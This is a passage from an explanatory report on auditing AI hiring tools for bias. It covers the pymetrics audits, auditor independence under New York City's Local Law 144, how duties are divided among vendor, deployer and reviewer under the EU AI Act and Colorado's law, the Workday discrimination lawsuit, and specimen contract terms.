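Two outside studies of pymetrics, the vendor of game-based hiring tests, reached conclusions that look contradictory. The first was *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, a pymetrics-funded audit that Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues published in 2021. The second was the 2026 study by Bommasani and colleagues, described earlier.

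| | 2021 audit | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Four university researchers and four pymetrics employees | Five university researchers |
| Main question | Does the vendor's test before launch enforce the four-fifths rule? | Did the models' recommendations have adverse impact on real applicants? |
| Material | Source code, documents and data; seven models | Scores and recommendations for 1,746 positions |
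| People in the bias test | Past players, with equal numbers from each group | Applicants to each position who stated their race |
| Result | Yes, with reasonable safeguards against error and manipulation | Adverse impact against Black applicants in about 11% of the positions tested |

The audit's independence deserves scrutiny, since pymetrics paid for it and pymetrics employees contributed to the paper's background, design and discussion. Wilson and colleagues state that the company didn't alter the audit's methods or results.

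But both results can be true, because pymetrics tested each model on a group drawn from its whole database, typically more than 10,000 people. The people who apply for one engineering job may play the games differently from that group, so a model can pass the vendor's test and still produce a gap among those applicants. The 2021 auditors checked whether pymetrics did what it had promised before launch, and nobody has shown that they got this wrong.

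The more useful criticism is of the audit's scope. All five of its questions were about fairness guarantees that Pymetrics had made. The company also told the auditors that it kept testing its models on real applicants after launch, but the audit didn't cover those tests, which might have revealed the problem years earlier. Funding may have influenced the scope, though we can't tell from two studies that differ in so many ways. A buyer reading any audit should first check whether the reviewer or the client chose the questions.

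The 2026 researchers weren't independent of the vendor either. Their contract gave pymetrics no veto over the findings, but either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will discourage other companies from sharing data. They suggest that legislators consider requiring companies to give researchers access, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for very large online platforms.

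### What a reviewer needs to see

| What the reviewer can use | What it makes possible | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Published totals | Checking the arithmetic and the possible effect of missing data | How the auditor chose the data |
| Queries to the system | Paired tests | Real applicants' results and the reason for a gap |
| Records of real decisions | Selection rates for each job and group | Why the model scores people as it does |
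| Code, model and training data | Tracing causes and searching for alternatives | What recruiters do with the scores |
| Staff, documents and the live process | Learning who set the cut-off and when people overrule the tool | Whatever nobody recorded or will admit |

Researchers can do some audits without the company's permission. *Algorithm Audits*, a web page by Christo Wilson's research group, distinguishes these from the group's audits with willing companies. A company that doesn't know about an audit can't narrow the audit's scope or choose its best model for testing. But the auditors have only the access any outsider has, which usually means they can send inputs and read the outputs.

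*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Stephen Casper and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can only query a system can miss failures that would be easier to find by looking inside the model, and have trouble explaining the failures they do find. The paper says auditors should also see how the developer built and tested the system. Vendors object that this exposes trade secrets, but a reviewer can work on the vendor's premises under a confidentiality agreement.

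For bias in a screening tool, their argument is strongest once somebody has found a gap. A reviewer who can only query the tool can show that changing a name changes the score, but can't retrain the model to see whether a fairer version would work as well. For finding the gap, records of real decisions are usually more useful than the code. The 2021 pymetrics auditors could read the source code, while the 2026 researchers found the gaps mainly from scores and applicants' answers about their race. A reviewer should therefore ask first for records broken down by job, then for the model and training data if the records show a problem.

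### What counts as independent

The rules for the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), require an auditor "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment". They permanently bar anyone who worked on the tool from auditing it, but they bar auditors from working for the employer or the vendor, or having a financial interest in either, only "during the bias audit".

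That wording leaves large gaps. An auditor could leave the vendor's staff on Friday and begin the audit on Monday, as long as they had never worked on the tool. They could also negotiate a job with the vendor during the audit and start the day after it ends. The definition doesn't specify who should choose or pay the auditor. It also doesn't limit how much of a firm's income may come from one client or require any qualification. The State Comptroller's staff found possible problems with auditors' independence even under this definition.

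Gujarat's ordinary audit system had stricter written rules. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. They still wrongly reported 29 of every 100 readings as compliant. Certificates and rotation are worth having, but they did little in Gujarat while plants chose and paid their auditors and nobody repeated the measurements.

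Two papers from 2022 call for stronger institutions around auditors. *Outsider Oversight*, by Raji and another group of colleagues, proposes a body to oversee auditors and secure their access to systems. This is compatible with Raji's earlier case for internal audits, because insiders can fix a product before launch, while outsiders can hold a company to account when it is reluctant to examine itself. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, by Sasha Costanza-Chock and colleagues, recommends that organisations publish key findings and that somebody evaluate the auditors, possibly through accreditation.

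Accreditation has begun, but not yet for the kind of test an employer needs. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard from 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify organisations' AI management systems. Such a certificate is evidence that an organisation has procedures for managing AI, but it doesn't show whether a CV tool selects women at 70% or 95% of the men's rate. The UK government's 2025 roadmap for the AI assurance industry starts with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills auditors need.

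Until a recognised licence exists, the employer has to judge reviewers itself. It can ask each firm for a sample report, the names of the people who will do the work, and a list of all its income from the vendor in recent years. Hall, whose law firm audited AI systems, also advises clients to find out which professional rules bind their auditors and whether confidentiality agreements apply. His own firm could almost never discuss its audits because most of them were legally privileged. This secrecy makes it hard for a new client to tell a careful auditor from a lenient one.

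### People affected by the system

Applicants and claimants notice faults that selection rates can miss. Hall gives the example of "screenout", in which people with disabilities can't use a hiring system at all, perhaps because they can't see the screen or the voice recognition doesn't understand them. If the employer counts only completed applications, the disabled applicants who finish might have an impact ratio of 1.00 even though many others gave up on the first page. Someone who uses a screen reader could find that fault quickly.

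They also deserve a say in questions that have no technical answer, such as whether a fraud tool should falsely accuse more people in order to miss fewer false claims. Engineers can calculate the options, but the choice affects who is harmed, and honest claimants who are wrongly accused would have to wait for their money. Costanza-Chock and colleagues recommend directly involving the people most likely to be harmed.

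Rezk and colleagues tried this kind of participation in three workshops with 21 people, who examined a search engine the researchers had built. The participants compared a simple keyword ranking with a more sophisticated one and looked at results that the researchers had manipulated. They raised concerns that standard measures of search quality don't cover, such as effects on society. But the sophisticated system seemed so competent that they scrutinised it less, and they missed some of the manipulation.

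The workshops were small, recruited volunteers through a university campus, and concerned search, not hiring. Still, the loss of scrutiny is a good reason to ask people what could go wrong before showing them a polished demonstration. An organisation also shouldn't treat a lack of objections in a meeting as evidence that its system is fair.

The employer could pay a few past applicants and some people from disability groups to try the application process before it writes the test plan. Afterwards, it should tell them which of their suggestions it tested and what it found. Otherwise, their names may lend credibility to an assessment they didn't influence.

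### Who should do what

No single owner has the knowledge, distance and credibility that an assessment needs, so it makes sense to divide the job by task.

| Task | Who should do it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Design the test | Internal review unit, after hearing from the technical team and affected people | The builders have a stake in which jobs, period and measures the plan includes |
| Run it | Technical team, following the written plan | It has the data and can repeat the test after every change |
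| Check it | Internal review unit, or an outside reviewer when the stakes are high | A person who didn't run the test is more likely to notice its mistakes |
| Sign off | A senior manager who doesn't depend on the tool to meet their own targets | Somebody with authority has to answer for continued use |

The technical team should be able to object to the plan, because a reviewer who misunderstands the data can design a meaningless test. The review unit makes the final choice and records the objection. Once testing starts, neither side should change the plan without a dated explanation.

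The checker needs the original records, not a spreadsheet the technical team has cleaned, because decisions about which applicants to exclude can change a ratio as much as the model does. For a tool used for many jobs, recalculating the ratios for a random sample of jobs may be enough. The checker should also include one or two jobs that recruiters or applicants have complained about.

Organisations often merge two decisions when they sign off on a test. A reviewer can confirm that the test followed the plan and that the figures are right, but the organisation should decide whether to keep using a tool with those figures. A manager shouldn't be able to use an auditor's signature to avoid responsibility for that decision. If the review unit disagrees with the manager, its written objection should go to the board.

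An outside reviewer is worth the cost when the law requires one, when a mistake could deprive people of their home, income or liberty, or when the internal unit has been overruled and still thinks it was right. One is also useful when the organisation has to convince people who have good reason to distrust it. For a tool that sorts internal training requests, a careful check by another department is probably enough.

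A small employer may have one person who understands the recruitment software and no review unit. It can hire an outside reviewer to write the test plan and check the results, and have its own analyst do the calculations. Someone who doesn't need to fill vacancies, such as the finance director, can choose the reviewer. If the budget covers only one of the reviewer's two jobs, the employer should pay for the plan, because a later reviewer can redo the calculations from the records but can't recover data that nobody kept.

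## Dividing the work between vendor, deployer and reviewer

An employer's own staff may be unable to finish an assessment because another company usually owns the model. The vendor has the model, the training data and a record of every update. The employer sets the cut-off and knows who got an interview and, if it asked, which groups applicants belong to. With that information, the employer can calculate the impact ratio at a cut-off of 75 points, which the vendor can't do without knowing who passed. But only the vendor can remove career breaks from the model's inputs and retrain it to find out why women do worse.

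A lawsuit against Workday, whose software more than 11,500 organisations use, shows how hard it can be to combine evidence held by a vendor with evidence held by its customers. Job applicants allege that Workday's AI screening tools discriminate by race, sex, age and disability, and they wanted its customers' applicant data as evidence. Some employers told them to get it from Workday. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that in May 2026 a judge refused to order Workday to produce the data, because it had no legal right to obtain the data from its customers on demand.

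CDF Labor Law (2026) quotes the contract clause behind the ruling, under which the customer "owns all right, title and interest" in its content. Workday stores the data on its own servers, but in separate password-protected accounts that it cannot freely open under its contracts. This helps protect applicants' privacy, but it also means a vendor may not be able to check real outcomes without its customers' permission.

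### Relying on a vendor's pooled audit

Vendors often commission one audit for all their customers. Under New York City's rules, an employer that has never used a tool can rely on an audit based entirely on other companies' applicants until a year after the audit's date. After that, it has to contribute its own records to any pooled audit it uses, but the rules set no minimum share, and the companies in the pool don't have to be hiring for similar jobs.

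The rules also don't require the data an employer contributes to include anyone's race or sex. The city doesn't let auditors infer missing characteristics, so an employer that never asks for them would only increase the number of "unknown" applicants in the audit.

Suppose the tool selects 200 of 400 men and 38 of 100 women at one employer, which gives an impact ratio of 0.76. At the vendor's other customers, it selects 10,000 of 20,000 men and 9,600 of 20,000 women. The pooled ratio is 0.96 with or without the first employer, because its applicants make up only 1.2% of the total. That employer could publish the pooled ratio and meet the city's requirement.

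A pooled audit is reasonable evidence for a company deciding whether to buy the tool. Once the company has its own applicants, it should ask the auditor for a separate table of results for them. This takes little extra work if the company's records are already in the pool.

### Who answers in law

In New York City, the employer is responsible for the audit even if the vendor arranges it, so an employer that accepts a vendor's audit without reading it risks a fine if the audit is invalid or out of date.

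The EU AI Act divides the duties for high-risk systems between vendor and deployer. These duties apply to recruitment tools from December 2027. The vendor must show that its system meets the requirements before selling it. Article 43 lets vendors make that assessment themselves for most of the listed uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. An approved outside body must assess biometric systems such as face matching, unless the vendor has followed official standards or specifications that cover the requirements. So an employer buying a CV tool shouldn't assume that anyone outside the vendor has examined it.

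After the sale, Article 72 requires the vendor to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, some of which deployers may provide. Deployers have their own duties under Article 26, in the text published by Osborne Clarke:

- Follow the vendor's instructions, and monitor the system on the basis of them.
- Give human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
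- Make sure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative.
- Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if they control them.
- Tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work.

The Act doesn't expressly require deployers to calculate selection rates by group. If the vendor's instructions don't mention bias, a deployer could monitor the system as instructed and never look for a gap between groups. Six months of logs is not enough for a yearly assessment, so an employer should keep the necessary records for longer, within the limits of data protection law.

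A deployer also becomes the vendor in law if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that writes a prompt to make a general language model screen CVs may well be doing the last of these. The original supplier normally has to help by providing documents and technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. If it did, the employer could have all the vendor's duties without knowing what the vendor knows about the system, so it should check the supplier's terms before writing the prompt.

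Colorado's new law, in force from 1 January 2027, divides liability for discrimination by relative fault. Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* explains that the vendor is liable if the deployer used the tool in a way the vendor intended, documented, marketed, configured or contracted for. The deployer is liable if it used the tool in some other way.

That line may be hard to draw, as the cut-off shows. If the vendor advertised a free choice of cut-off, an employer that chose 75 points can argue that it used the tool as intended. If the vendor warned in the documentation that gaps widen above 70, the vendor has the better argument. Vendors must also document known limitations and give notice of substantial modifications, so who pays may depend on the quality of those documents and notices.

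The law also voids contract clauses that make one side pay for the other's discrimination. A vendor can still protect itself by contract against a customer's unintended use if it has met its documentation duties. The law does not itself make each side liable for the whole loss. If a court assigned 70% of a $100,000 loss to a vendor that had gone bankrupt, the applicant might recover only the employer's $30,000, unless existing law allowed more.

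### The Workday lawsuit

No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. The rulings so far concern whether applicants can sue a vendor, and on what terms.

Derek Mobley, who brought the case, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let him sue Workday as an agent of its customers (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). Federal discrimination laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to Workday the job of rejecting or advancing applicants.

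Lin supported this with a hypothetical tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college. The vendor knows the tool does this, but the employers using it don't. The employers have not discriminated intentionally, so unless the vendor is liable, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination. The employers could still face a disparate-impact claim, but the vendor that caused the harm would avoid liability.

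Not every software company is an agent on this reasoning. Strydom (2026) explains in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* that if an employer filters out applicants over 40 with a spreadsheet, the spreadsheet's maker takes no part in the decision. The age claim therefore covers only people whose applications went through Workday AI features that the employer had switched on. A cut-off applied to an AI score falls in between, since the vendor's model produces the score and the employer decides what to do with it. The court has not decided whether employers' preferences or Workday's algorithms caused any gap in outcomes.

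Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action in May 2025, and more than 15,000 people have joined. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the test for such a ruling as a "low bar", so the ruling is little evidence that the claim will succeed.

In June 2026 Lin also let claims under California law go ahead. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, report that she concluded a vendor acting as an agent is directly liable under that law for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable too. In another surviving claim, according to HR Dive, a woman with asthma who has had cancer alleges that the tools can screen people out because of medical leave. A model that marks down career breaks, like the one in the specimen plan, could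 raise the same issue. In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately against a ruling on the age claims (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

Workday tried to break up the group claims on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which summarises the filings. The company argues that its customers decided whom to reject, and that each customer switches on and configures the features itself. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000. The applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained contains no ages.

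One of Workday's arguments is that the applicants reported rejection or silence both from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that didn't. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because most applications end that way everywhere. Finding out whether the features made a difference would require comparing rejection rates by age at the two sets of employers, and nobody has put together the data for this.

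A hearing on both motions is due on 9 March 2027. Even if Workday wins both, individual applicants could still pursue their own claims, and Workday's main defence would be a reason to direct those claims at its customers. An employer should keep a dated record of which features it switched on, what settings it chose and why. Otherwise it may have to explain in court a setting chosen by someone who has since left.

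### One accountable person for each task

When two or three organisations are involved, each can reasonably believe that another is checking for bias. The table assigns each task to one person, who is accountable for it even if others do the work. It covers a large deployer, which has analysts and an internal review unit, and a small one, which buys both its software and its expertise.

| Task | Large deployer | Small deployer | What the vendor supplies |
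|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Head of internal review | Outside reviewer | Version history and known weaknesses |
| Data | Head of the technical team | HR manager | Every score, in a usable format |
| Test | Lead analyst | Outside reviewer | Access for paired tests |
| Review | Head of internal review | Second analyst, hired for a day or two | Answers about how the model works |
| Sign-off | Chief operating officer | Managing director | Nothing |
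| Fix | Head of recruitment | HR manager | A corrected model, if the model is at fault |
| Retest | Head of internal review | Outside reviewer | The old model's scores for new applicants |
| Publication | Head of compliance | Managing director | Details of any pooled data |

The vendor contributes to nearly every task but isn't accountable for any of them, because it can't decide whether this employer should keep using the tool. It still has its own legal duties for the model. The head of recruitment is accountable for the fix because, if the model is at fault, they can switch it off even though they can't repair it.

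The small deployer's reviewer both plans and runs the test, so a second analyst has to check it. If New York City's law covers the tool, the large deployer also needs an outside auditor to do the required calculations, because its own staff don't count as independent.

### What the contract should include

The employer has the most influence over the vendor before it signs. These terms suit the CV-scoring tool, and the periods are only examples.

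| Term | Specimen entry |
|---|---|
| Records | Within ten working days of a request, the vendor supplies each score with its application number, date, job, model version and cut-off. It keeps them for three years |
| Right to test | The employer and its reviewer may send paired applications through the live account. The vendor doesn't train on them |
| Vendor's own tests | The vendor supplies the plan, counts and results of its bias tests, including any the model failed |
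| Changes | The vendor gives 30 days' notice of a new model version and keeps the old one available for 90 days. New features stay off until the employer turns them on |
| Duty to fix | The vendor helps to find the cause of any adverse impact within 30 days. If the cause is the model, it supplies a corrected version within 90 days |
| Exit | The employer may leave without penalty if the vendor misses a deadline or the corrected model fails its retest |
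| Cost | The vendor pays to repair the model and to retest after its own updates. The employer pays for tests after changing its settings. They share the cost if nobody can find the cause |

The records term requires the vendor to send the scores to the employer, so the employer does not have to send the vendor data on applicants' race or disability. This matters legally in the EU because the exception that permits using sensitive data to detect bias bans passing that data to others.

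The rule on new features matters because an employer that tested last year's product may now be running a different one. Strydom warns that a platform can gain features after an employer has configured it. Workday bought HiredScore, which makes two of the three disputed features, after the lawsuit had begun.

Vendors may resist handing over their own test results. Workday states in its public "AI Fact Sheet" that it tests for bias, but the May 2026 ruling let it withhold the results from the applicants. Attorney-client privilege applied because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Maatman and colleagues recommend that companies structure their tests this way, which may be sound advice for a defendant but leaves customers unable to check the vendor's claim. The contract should therefore require the vendor to run a separate test for its customers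 and share the results.

A small employer may not be able to change a large vendor's standard contract, but it can ask whether bigger customers already have these terms, or negotiate jointly with other small customers. If it can get only one term, it should insist on the records, because neither it nor a later reviewer can measure the gap without them. The subscription should include exports, since charging for each one would discourage testing.

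### Terms for the reviewer

The Gujarat experiment described in the previous section is good evidence that auditors report more honestly when the organisation they judge doesn't choose and pay them. The board's audit committee can choose the auditor and pay them from a budget that the recruitment department doesn't control. For a pooled audit, a small panel of customers could choose the auditor, and the vendor could collect a fixed fee through subscriptions.

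The employer should change reviewers about every three years. New York City doesn't require this, and the drawback is that each new firm has to learn the data. The outgoing firm should hand over its plan and code, and both firms should test the same job using the same records. If their ratios differ, the employer will know that part of any change between years comes from the method.

The reviewer shouldn't also sell the repair. If it did, it would have a reason to find faults it could charge to fix, and it would later have to judge its own work. It can explain the cause of a fault and describe the options for fixing it, but someone else should make the repair. In New York City, making the repair could also disqualify the reviewer from future audits of the tool, since the rules bar anyone who helped develop a tool from auditing it.

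The reviewer needs a right to publish its methods and results. The employer and the vendor might get 30 days to correct factual errors and remove personal data or genuine trade secrets, but neither should have a veto. The vendor has to agree to these terms too, because its licence could otherwise forbid customers to disclose test results. If either company misquotes the report, the reviewer should be free to correct the misquotation publicly.

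The reviewer should be able to meet the audit committee without managers present. If the employer ends the review early, the committee should still receive the findings so far. The contract shouldn't penalise the reviewer for reporting a suspected breach of the law to a regulator.

### Public agencies

Virginia ODGA's guidebook applies many of these ideas to state purchasing. Agencies must ask vendors for their test methods, the sample size for each group, known biases and a way for customers to run their own tests. The guidebook treats a vendor's failure to provide these as a "red flag". Agencies then test the system on their own population and pilot it with a small group. If they find a disparate impact with no legal justification, they can't deploy the system until they have fixed the problem. This is a much stronger rule than New York City's duty to publish.

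The guidebook also recommends contract terms, including a performance guarantee for each protected group and a right to end the contract if the vendor can't fix the bias. The guarantee needs careful wording because a vendor can't control who applies or where the agency sets its cut-off. In hiring, a guaranteed selection rate might also tempt the vendor to adjust scores by race or sex, which federal law forbids. Guaranteeing accuracy for each group on agreed test data would be safer.

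Responsibility within the agency is less clear. The guidebook names a system owner with overall responsibility and lists events that staff should escalate, such as an impact ratio below 0.80 or complaints about bias. But it doesn't specify who receives the escalation or how quickly they must act. Its "independent validation" is independent of the vendor, but not necessarily of the department that wants the tool.

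New York City doesn't even have a full list of the AI its agencies use. State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli examined the city's AI governance in 2023, separately from his audit of the hiring law. His follow-up found that by April 2026 the city had only partly carried out his recommendations, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*. The city had set up a steering committee and begun assessing risks, but some assessments were voluntary, agencies reported their own tools, and the public had no formal way to raise concerns.

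The city's technology office replied that its annual report in March documented a record number of tools. That could reflect better reporting, wider use or both, so the number alone doesn't show whether the list is closer to complete. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, due by June 2026, is supposed to analyse agencies' tools and handle complaints. In July City Hall said the budget included six positions for it, but by late August the city had announced nothing more.

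Self-reporting is likely to miss tools that an agency doesn't think of as AI. The city could catch some of them by refusing to pay for new software until the agency has registered it and named the person responsible for testing it. This wouldn't catch free tools, or AI features that a vendor adds to software the agency already owns, so agencies would need to register those when they start using them.
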